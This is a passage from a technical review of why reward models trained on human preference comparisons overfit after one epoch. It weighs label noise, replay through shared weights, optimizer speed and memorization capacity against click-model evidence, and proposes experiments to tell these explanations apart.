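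Shared features don't rule out the noise explanation. A large model can learn general patterns and also store details of individual pairs, and the example may describe those details fairly well. If so, we would expect memorization to be strongest where labels conflict with the general pattern or where people are divided. But Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorized pairs with a clear preference more than contested ones. This fits the explanation's claim that the loss always rewards a wider margin. It fits the claim about noise less well, because a clear preference is less likely to be an accident.

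### Removing suspect labels

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* has the best direct test of the noise explanation. It uses the average margin from its ten models to measure preference strength, and treats labels with negative averages as probably wrong. GPT-4's judgments support this, agreeing with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of the pairs with strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

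When the researchers trained on all the data, accuracy on the original validation set peaked at about 4,500 updates, near the end of the first epoch (roughly 4,800 updates), and then declined. When they trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences, leaving out the suspect ones, accuracy didn't fall as training continued.

The noise explanation predicts this result, but removing the suspect pairs makes the data easier as well as cleaner. The ten models had flagged pairs that contradicted what they learned from the rest of the data. Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but others may record a real minority taste or a difficult judgment.

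Another of their results shows that a model can overfit even when few labels are wrong. They trained a reward model on only the 10% of the data with the strongest preferences. Training loss quickly fell towards zero while validation loss rose, and they concluded that the model had learned superficial patterns. Label smoothing, which replaces each label of 1 with 1 − α, helped. With α = 0.1, the training loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2 and rises if the margin widens further.

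The researchers tried reversing or smoothing the most suspect labels in the full data set. Reward models trained on the changed labels were more stable than the ordinary one across three validation sets, and they made chatbot training steadier. GPT-4 judged the resulting chatbots clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests. However, the ordinary model scored higher on the original human labels. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to noise, which is reasonable if GPT-4's labels are closer to the truth than people's. If the human labels contain real preferences that GPT-4 doesn't share, the correction has removed some of them.

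### Soft labels in practice

Cohere used soft labels (probabilities) in the two-stage training described in *Command A*. For the first stage, a group of reward models relabeled the lower-quality comparisons. For the second stage, labels came from the strength of people's preferences or from groups of models. Cohere moved pairs back to the first stage if the models contradicted the human annotators. The most trusted comparisons got a label of 0.999, and trusted ties got 0.5.

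A soft label of 0.5 holds the two rewards equal, while 0.999 lets the margin grow to 6.9, so the limit is loose for the trusted pairs. Cohere doesn't report how much the soft labels helped, or whether the second-epoch collapse happened with them or with hard labels. It chose not to repeat data, which suggests that it didn't think soft labels were enough.

Lin and colleagues discard doubtful pairs instead of softening them. They train an initial reward model, then keep the pairs whose two responses it scores furthest apart, in either direction. To check this, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the widest score margins, GPT-4 was unanimous on more than half and matched the original labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the narrowest margins, it was unanimous on fewer than 40% and matched the labels less than 50% of the time. GPT-4 also judged chatbots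 to be better when their reward models were trained on the filtered data. But this filtering concentrates training on clear-cut pairs, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found problems when a model trained only on pairs of that kind.

### Does more noise make extra epochs worse?

If noise causes the overfitting, noisier labels should make repeated training more harmful. The closest evidence comes from process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of comparing whole responses. *SCAN* (2025) found that these models overfitted rapidly over several epochs when trained on synthetic labels, and more slowly when trained on human labels.

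The synthetic labels come from letting a language model continue from each step and checking whether it reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains that these labels are noisy because a wrong step gets a good label if the model later corrects itself, and a correct step gets a bad one if the later reasoning fails. Like Iterative Data Smoothing, the paper's remedy refines the labels as training proceeds. The comparison in *SCAN* supports the noise explanation, although *SCAN* gives no figures for the comparison and the two kinds of data probably differed in more than their noise.

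To add noise, *PaTaRM* (2025) flipped random labels in the training data of a Bradley–Terry model. The model's best performance declined steadily as the noise increased, and fell to chance under severe corruption. This shows that noise limits what a reward model can learn, which would be true in the first epoch as well.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for five epochs on HelpSteer2, using a loss designed for graded preferences. The average RewardBench score was 84.3% with the original labels and 75.7% when half of them were replaced by arbitrary ones. This suggests that noise and repetition together are not enough to destroy a model's rankings. However, the graded loss and the regularization may have protected the models, and the paper reports no scores after one epoch for comparison.

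None of these experiments varied both the noise and the number of epochs in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. This would be fairly simple to do with Aouad and colleagues' setup, which already has noisy and noiseless labels for the same pairs. If noise is the main cause, a second epoch should do much more damage with the noisy labels than with the noiseless ones. Similar damage with both would mean that the repetition itself had to be the cause.

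## Do the click-model mechanisms explain reward models?

The click-model mechanisms only partly explain overfitting in reward models. A reward model has no rarely updated embedding row for each response, so the rare-ID explanation doesn't directly apply. Replaying examples could still do harm, because any trained weight can retain information about a label, but no published experiment seems to have shown that it does. Large updates and noisy labels fit the reward-model evidence better, but neither predicts a sudden drop in performance at the epoch boundary.

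| Mechanism | Prediction for reward models | Evidence so far | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare embedding rows | Early overfitting needs a trainable table with rare entries | Models that train only dense weights also get worse after one epoch | Poor |
| Growing norms | Held-out loss rises as the weights grow | No known measurements of the weights by epoch | Unknown |
| Replay and self-influence | Held-out loss jumps early in the second epoch | Training loss drops at the boundary, with no clear report of a matching jump in held-out loss | Possible |
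| Fast optimizers | Extra epochs do more harm at higher learning rates | A second epoch helped at low learning rates and hurt at a high one | Good, but not specific |
| Noisy one-bit labels | Overconfidence grows with each pass, and softer or cleaner labels help | Held-out loss rises, and softer or cleaner labels seem to help | Good for a gradual decline, poor for a collapse |

### No row for each response

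The handbag's row in a click model changes only when the handbag appears, so one user's click can dominate it. The closest equivalent in a language model is the table of token vectors, where the rows for rare tokens also get little training. But a reward model can overfit without changing that table. Verhoeven and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps each original matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. They applied it to the dense projection matrices inside each layer, so the token table presumably stayed frozen. Validation loss and accuracy were still best after one epoch.

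Remedies for rare rows would have no effect here. Li and Lyu's optimizer, AdamAR, shrinks only weights that have gone without updates. The trained weights in a dense matrix change in every batch, so AdamAR would behave like ordinary Adam.

Li and Lyu's broader explanation, that growing norms loosen the bound on error, could apply to reward models because the bound also includes the sizes of the dense matrices, but there is little evidence for it. Verhoeven and colleagues added a centering loss, which keeps rewards close to zero, and their models still got worse. However, a centering loss usually acts on the sum of the two rewards in a pair, so the margin between them can still grow. Lettich and Gupta found that even in click models, norms can grow while validation loss improves.

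### How replay could work in shared weights

Looking up an ID's row in an embedding table is equivalent to multiplying the table by a vector x that has a 1 in that ID's position and 0 everywhere else. A dense layer does the same multiplication, but its x can contain any real numbers.

Suppose a layer computes Wx, and a training example produces a gradient g at the layer's output. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by −ηgxᵀ. If the layer later receives x′, that update changes its output by

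−ηg(x · x′).

In an embedding table, x · x′ is 1 when two examples share an ID and 0 when they don't. In a reward model, x is an internal state, and x · x′ is larger the more similar the two states are. A label for one frog story therefore affects the model's output most on that same story, somewhat less on another frog story, and least on a soup recipe. Replay can in principle happen in a reward model too, but other examples overwrite more of the trace each label leaves than they would in a click model.

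For self-influence to do harm, some part of the model must also learn to exploit the trace. The scoring layer could do this. Write the reward as r = w · h, where h is the internal state at the last token and w is the scoring layer. Fitting a comparison with margin m pushes h_chosen by a(1 − σ(m))w and h_rejected by the same amount in the opposite direction, where a is the step size. If these shifts survive until the comparison returns, they add

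2a(1 − σ(m))‖w‖²

to its margin. The addition always favors the recorded choice, and it grows with the length of w. Replay therefore gives training an extra reason to lengthen w, much as it makes a click model's shared network more sensitive to rare rows.

A longer w also widens the margins of new comparisons. If 73% of people prefer response A, doubling w from its best length raises the margin from about 1 to 2 and the expected loss from 0.58 to 0.67, but A still ranks first. This simplified version of self-influence would worsen held-out loss without changing accuracy, roughly as in some of the reward-model reports. However, ordinary overfitting to each label would produce the same pattern.

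The most suggestive evidence for replay comes from InstructGPT, whose reward model no longer overfitted in its first epoch once all of a prompt's comparisons were put in the same batch. With this grouping, the model made its predictions for a prompt before training on any of that prompt's labels, as in the first epoch of a click model, but the grouping also had other effects.

There is little evidence about when reward models start to overfit. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, held-out accuracy peaked about 300 updates before the end of the first epoch and then declined. The peak is close enough to the epoch boundary to be compatible with replay, but if the decline really began before the boundary, it would need another cause.

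### What optimizers and noise can explain

Zhang and colleagues found that click models were more likely to get worse in the second epoch when trained with faster optimizers. Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch hurt reward models only at the highest learning rate. These results are consistent, but they don't favor one mechanism over another, because larger updates would speed up nearly any kind of overfitting.

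The reward-model result raises a question about the one-epoch convention. *RLBFF* tested learning rates of 0.000001, 0.000002 and 0.000003 for each of its Bradley–Terry models, but only for one epoch. Malik and colleagues' models improved with a second epoch at both the lowest and highest of those rates. The two projects used different data, so a second epoch might not have helped *RLBFF*'s models, but testing only one epoch couldn't show whether it would.

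Both fields have noisy labels, but Zhang and colleagues' results show that noise causes a sudden fall only if the model can also memorize the noise. When they removed the product IDs from their click model, the fall disappeared, even though the labels were just as noisy.

Noise and self-influence are also compatible explanations. In Lettich and Gupta's one-number model, the gap between the best weight for fresh labels and the best weight for replayed ones depends on the row's error variance, ν²/N. If the stored labels had no noise, ν² would be zero, the gap would vanish, and replay would do no harm in this model.

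Zhu and colleagues attribute reward-model overfitting to random variation in the labels, but add that bias may also contribute. A consistent bias is less likely to explain a fall in held-out performance. If labelers always favor longer answers, they will also favor them in the held-out data.

### Why similar curves don't prove a shared cause

Both kinds of model change abruptly at the epoch boundary, but this similarity alone doesn't establish that they share a mechanism. In Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models, training loss dropped and the gradient norm jumped, while in Zhang and colleagues' click model, the optimizer's updates to the dense layers grew.

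Gradient norm and update size differ because Adam rescales each gradient before using it. If all gradients became ten times larger and stayed that way, Adam's steps would grow at first and then return to about their old size. Steps can also grow while the gradients stay the same size if successive gradients start to point in the same direction.

Training loss can also drop at an epoch boundary for reasons that have little to do with harmful overfitting. Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, studied small BERT language models trained with Adam. Training loss fell sharply at the start of each epoch and rose slowly during it, though it fell overall. The pattern nearly vanished when they kept the examples in the same order every epoch, and vanished completely when they drew each batch at random from the whole data set, which removes epochs.

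Reshuffling explains much of this. When the order changes every epoch, the first example of a new epoch last appeared, on average, half an epoch earlier, and the final example one and a half epochs earlier. The model has had less time to forget the early examples, so its loss on them is lower.

Liu and Ma also give an example in which the model learns nothing. The data consist of two batches, with losses θ and 1 − θ, so the total loss is always 1. Training starts at θ = 0.5, takes steps of 0.1, and reverses the order of the batches each epoch. The recorded losses are 0.5 and then 0.6 in each epoch, so the loss drops from 0.6 to 0.5 at the epoch boundary even though the model is no better or worse than before.

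Reshuffling can't account for the drop at a reward model's first epoch boundary, where training moves from new examples to familiar ones. But it could explain part of the later drops, which Verhoeven and colleagues saw in runs of up to ten epochs. Liu and Ma found that the sawtooth is stronger in larger models and doesn't necessarily indicate overfitting. Only held-out measurements can show whether harm begins at the boundary, and in click models they show that it does.

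### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce written examples, and developers often repeat those examples many times. InstructGPT's developers fine-tuned for 16 epochs, although validation loss rose after the first, and chose the final version by its reward-model score rather than its validation loss. Li and Lyu note that this early rise in loss resembles the one-epoch phenomenon in click models, and leave the resemblance for future work.

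Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a much larger benefit from repetition. Their training examples were worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens, written by other AI models. They kept the number of updates at 51,200 and varied how many different examples the model saw. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

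| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Olmo3-7B training tokens predicted correctly | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B did best after it had almost completely memorized its training examples, even though its validation loss kept rising. The smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at eight epochs and then lost most of its gain, so repetition has limits here too. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for one epoch, so the comparison doesn't unfairly favor repetition.

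Extra passes over the same examples also helped. In a separate experiment, Olmo3-7B trained on 6,400 examples with solutions from a larger Qwen model scored 10.6% after one epoch and 24.1% after four.

Much of the benefit came from learning to finish solutions. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their attempts, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished attempt has no answer to mark. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. Repetition therefore seems to have taught the model to finish long solutions, which it could learn from almost any example. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the underlying cause as an open problem.

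### One noisy bit against thousands of tokens

A comparison label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. A written solution provides a target at every token. This difference could explain why repetition helps fine-tuning more than it helps reward models.

The useful part of a preference label is smaller still. Suppose that 73% of people prefer one of two responses, and that beforehand either response is equally likely to be the favorite. One person's choice then provides

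1 + 0.73 log₂ 0.73 + 0.27 log₂ 0.27 = 0.16 bits

about which response most people prefer. The remaining 0.84 bits depend on who happened to label the pair. A model that memorizes the label perfectly has mostly stored chance.

By contrast, if each token in a 5,000-token solution carried only half a bit of information that the model couldn't already predict, the solution would provide 2,500 bits. Many of those bits would concern habits that recur in other solutions, such as checking a step or stating the answer at the end.

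The small amount of information in each label is probably part of the explanation, but it can't determine how sharply performance falls, because click labels also carry at most one bit and click models deteriorate much more abruptly than most reward models seem to. Fine-tuned language models also overfit, as measured by validation loss, despite all their target tokens.

Developers judge a fine-tuned model by the text it writes, where greater confidence can help. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error at each token, it gets through a 10,000-token solution 37% of the time. If greater confidence halves that chance, the success rate rises to 61%. A reward model doesn't get this benefit because its output is the score itself, and an exaggerated margin between scores makes its predicted preferences less accurate.

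Labels with little information don't necessarily lead to more memorization, either. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) taught a model three-digit addition using the same adapter with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own answers. At the same accuracy, fine-tuning had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as GRPO had. GRPO isn't reward-model training, but the result suggests that if one-bit labels make repetition more harmful, it's because the labels are so noisy.

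*RLBFF* trains its generative reward models for three epochs, which is a further complication because those models also learn to give yes-or-no verdicts. One possible reason for the longer training is that the models generate text with some randomness, so a repeated example may not produce the same text twice.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) falls between the two cases. It trains a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Let π be the probability that the chatbot gives to a response and π_ref the probability from a frozen copy of its starting version. DPO defines the margin as

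m = β[log(π_chosen/π_ref,chosen) − log(π_rejected/π_ref,rejected)],

where β is a constant, and minimizes −log σ(m). This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the change in log-probability acting as the reward.

A DPO model generates text, like a fine-tuned model, but learns from one noisy bit per comparison, like a reward model. The gradient reaches every token in both responses, but a single prediction error, 1 − σ(m), scales it. The extra tokens give the model more ways to fit the label without making the label more informative.

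They also make it easy for the model to become overconfident. With β = 0.1, a margin of 3 requires the bracket to equal 30. If each response has 300 tokens, the model can reach that by making each chosen token about 5% more likely and each rejected token about 5% less likely. Its held-out preference loss could therefore get much worse while its writing changed only slightly.

DPO could help separate the explanations. If noisy labels and the Bradley–Terry loss limit reward models to one epoch, a DPO model's held-out preference loss should start rising at a similar point on the same data, even if its text keeps improving. If that loss doesn't rise for many more epochs, the labels can't be the whole explanation. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest future work on what DPO models memorize.

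### Is there room to memorize the labels?

A reward model has far more capacity than it needs to memorize its labels. COMMUNITY, the larger of Verhoeven and colleagues' two data sets, has 137,000 comparisons, but they come from only 45,800 choices, because users picked the best of four responses and each pick settled three comparisons. A choice among four carries at most 2 bits, so the labels carry at most 91,600 bits in total. The model receives the responses as input, so it only has to memorize which one won.

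Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random data, which has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. Tan and colleagues applied the same method to LoRA and found that most adapters on a small language model could store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight.

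At that rate, the 22.5 million adapter weights in Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models could hold 45 to 77 million bits, about 330 to 560 times the 137,000-bit limit. An adapter on Pythia-70M, a small public language model, stored only 0.73 bits per weight in the training time allowed, but even at this rate the reward models' adapter weights could hold 16 million bits.

By the same arithmetic, a click model has to keep most of its memorized labels in its embedding tables, while a reward model can keep them in its shared weights. The dense layers in Zhang and colleagues' click model have fewer than 30,000 weights, which at 3.6 bits each could store about 108,000 bits. At a click rate of 2%, the labels of their ten million examples carry about 1.4 million bits. That is too much for the dense layers but fits easily in the embedding tables, which hold 180 million numbers. The 3.6-bit estimate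 comes from language models and is only a rough guide here, but the labels carry about 13 times as many bits as it suggests the dense layers could store.

Capacity doesn't explain when the harm begins, because a reward model has as much capacity in its first epoch as in its second. Capacity estimates also describe what a model can store after many repetitions. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, an adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98% of 800 random sequences, but only after about 1,300 passes over them. How much of a label the model retains after a single pass depends on the size of the update and how much of it later updates overwrite.

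### Experiments that could settle the question

No published study seems to have tested directly whether self-influence drives overfitting in reward models. Several of the click-model experiments would be fairly easy to adapt, though all would need frequent measurements of held-out loss and accuracy around the epoch boundary.

A useful control would be to draw every batch at random from the whole data set, as Liu and Ma did. After as many draws as there are comparisons, the model would have missed about 37% of them and seen many others more than once. Replay would increase gradually instead of starting all at once at the second epoch. If held-out loss rose suddenly in ordinary training but only gently with random drawing, the sudden start of replay would probably be the cause.

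**Freezing part of the model.** After one normal epoch, researchers could continue training only a reward model's scoring layer, only its backbone (everything below that layer), or both. In Zhang and colleagues' click model, training the shared network alone was enough to reproduce the fall in test performance. If training the scoring layer alone did the same in a reward model, that layer would probably be fitting to traces the first epoch left in the backbone. But a scoring layer is a single vector of perhaps a few thousand weights, so the absence of a fall would be only weak evidence against this explanation. The experiment should also freeze the model at several other depths.

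Resetting a reward model's adapters between epochs would imitate MEDA, in which Liu and colleagues reset the embedding tables for each epoch and keep the shared network. Resetting every adapter would just restart the reward model's training, so a better experiment would reset only the lower-layer adapters, then only the upper-layer ones. If either reset prevented the harm, it would show roughly where the damaging information is. But like MEDA, it would erase ordinary noise along with the traces that self-influence depends on.

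**Changing the order of updates.** Lettich and Gupta's experiment would test self-influence most clearly. For each batch in the first epoch, one version would update the backbone, score the same comparisons again, and then update the scoring layer. The other would update the scoring layer first. Both would use the same noisy labels and the same number of updates. If only the backbone-first version raised held-out loss, and its scoring layer also became more sensitive, self-influence would be a real danger for reward models. As with click models, the effect could be larger than in an ordinary second epoch.

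Relabeling the training pairs before the second epoch would test whether repeated labels cause the overfitting. The test requires simulated preferences with known probabilities, such as those Zhu and colleagues used. In the second epoch, one model would keep its old labels and another would get new, independently drawn labels for the same pairs. If held-out loss got worse only with the old labels, the repeated labels would be the cause. If it got worse with both, the cause would have to be the repeated text or the additional updates. Because new labels also provide new information, a third model should train on entirely new pairs to show how much fresh data helps in general.

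Zhu and colleagues' method comes close to this test because it changes the labels between epochs. But the new labels still depend on the old ones, so we can't infer from its success what would happen with independent labels.
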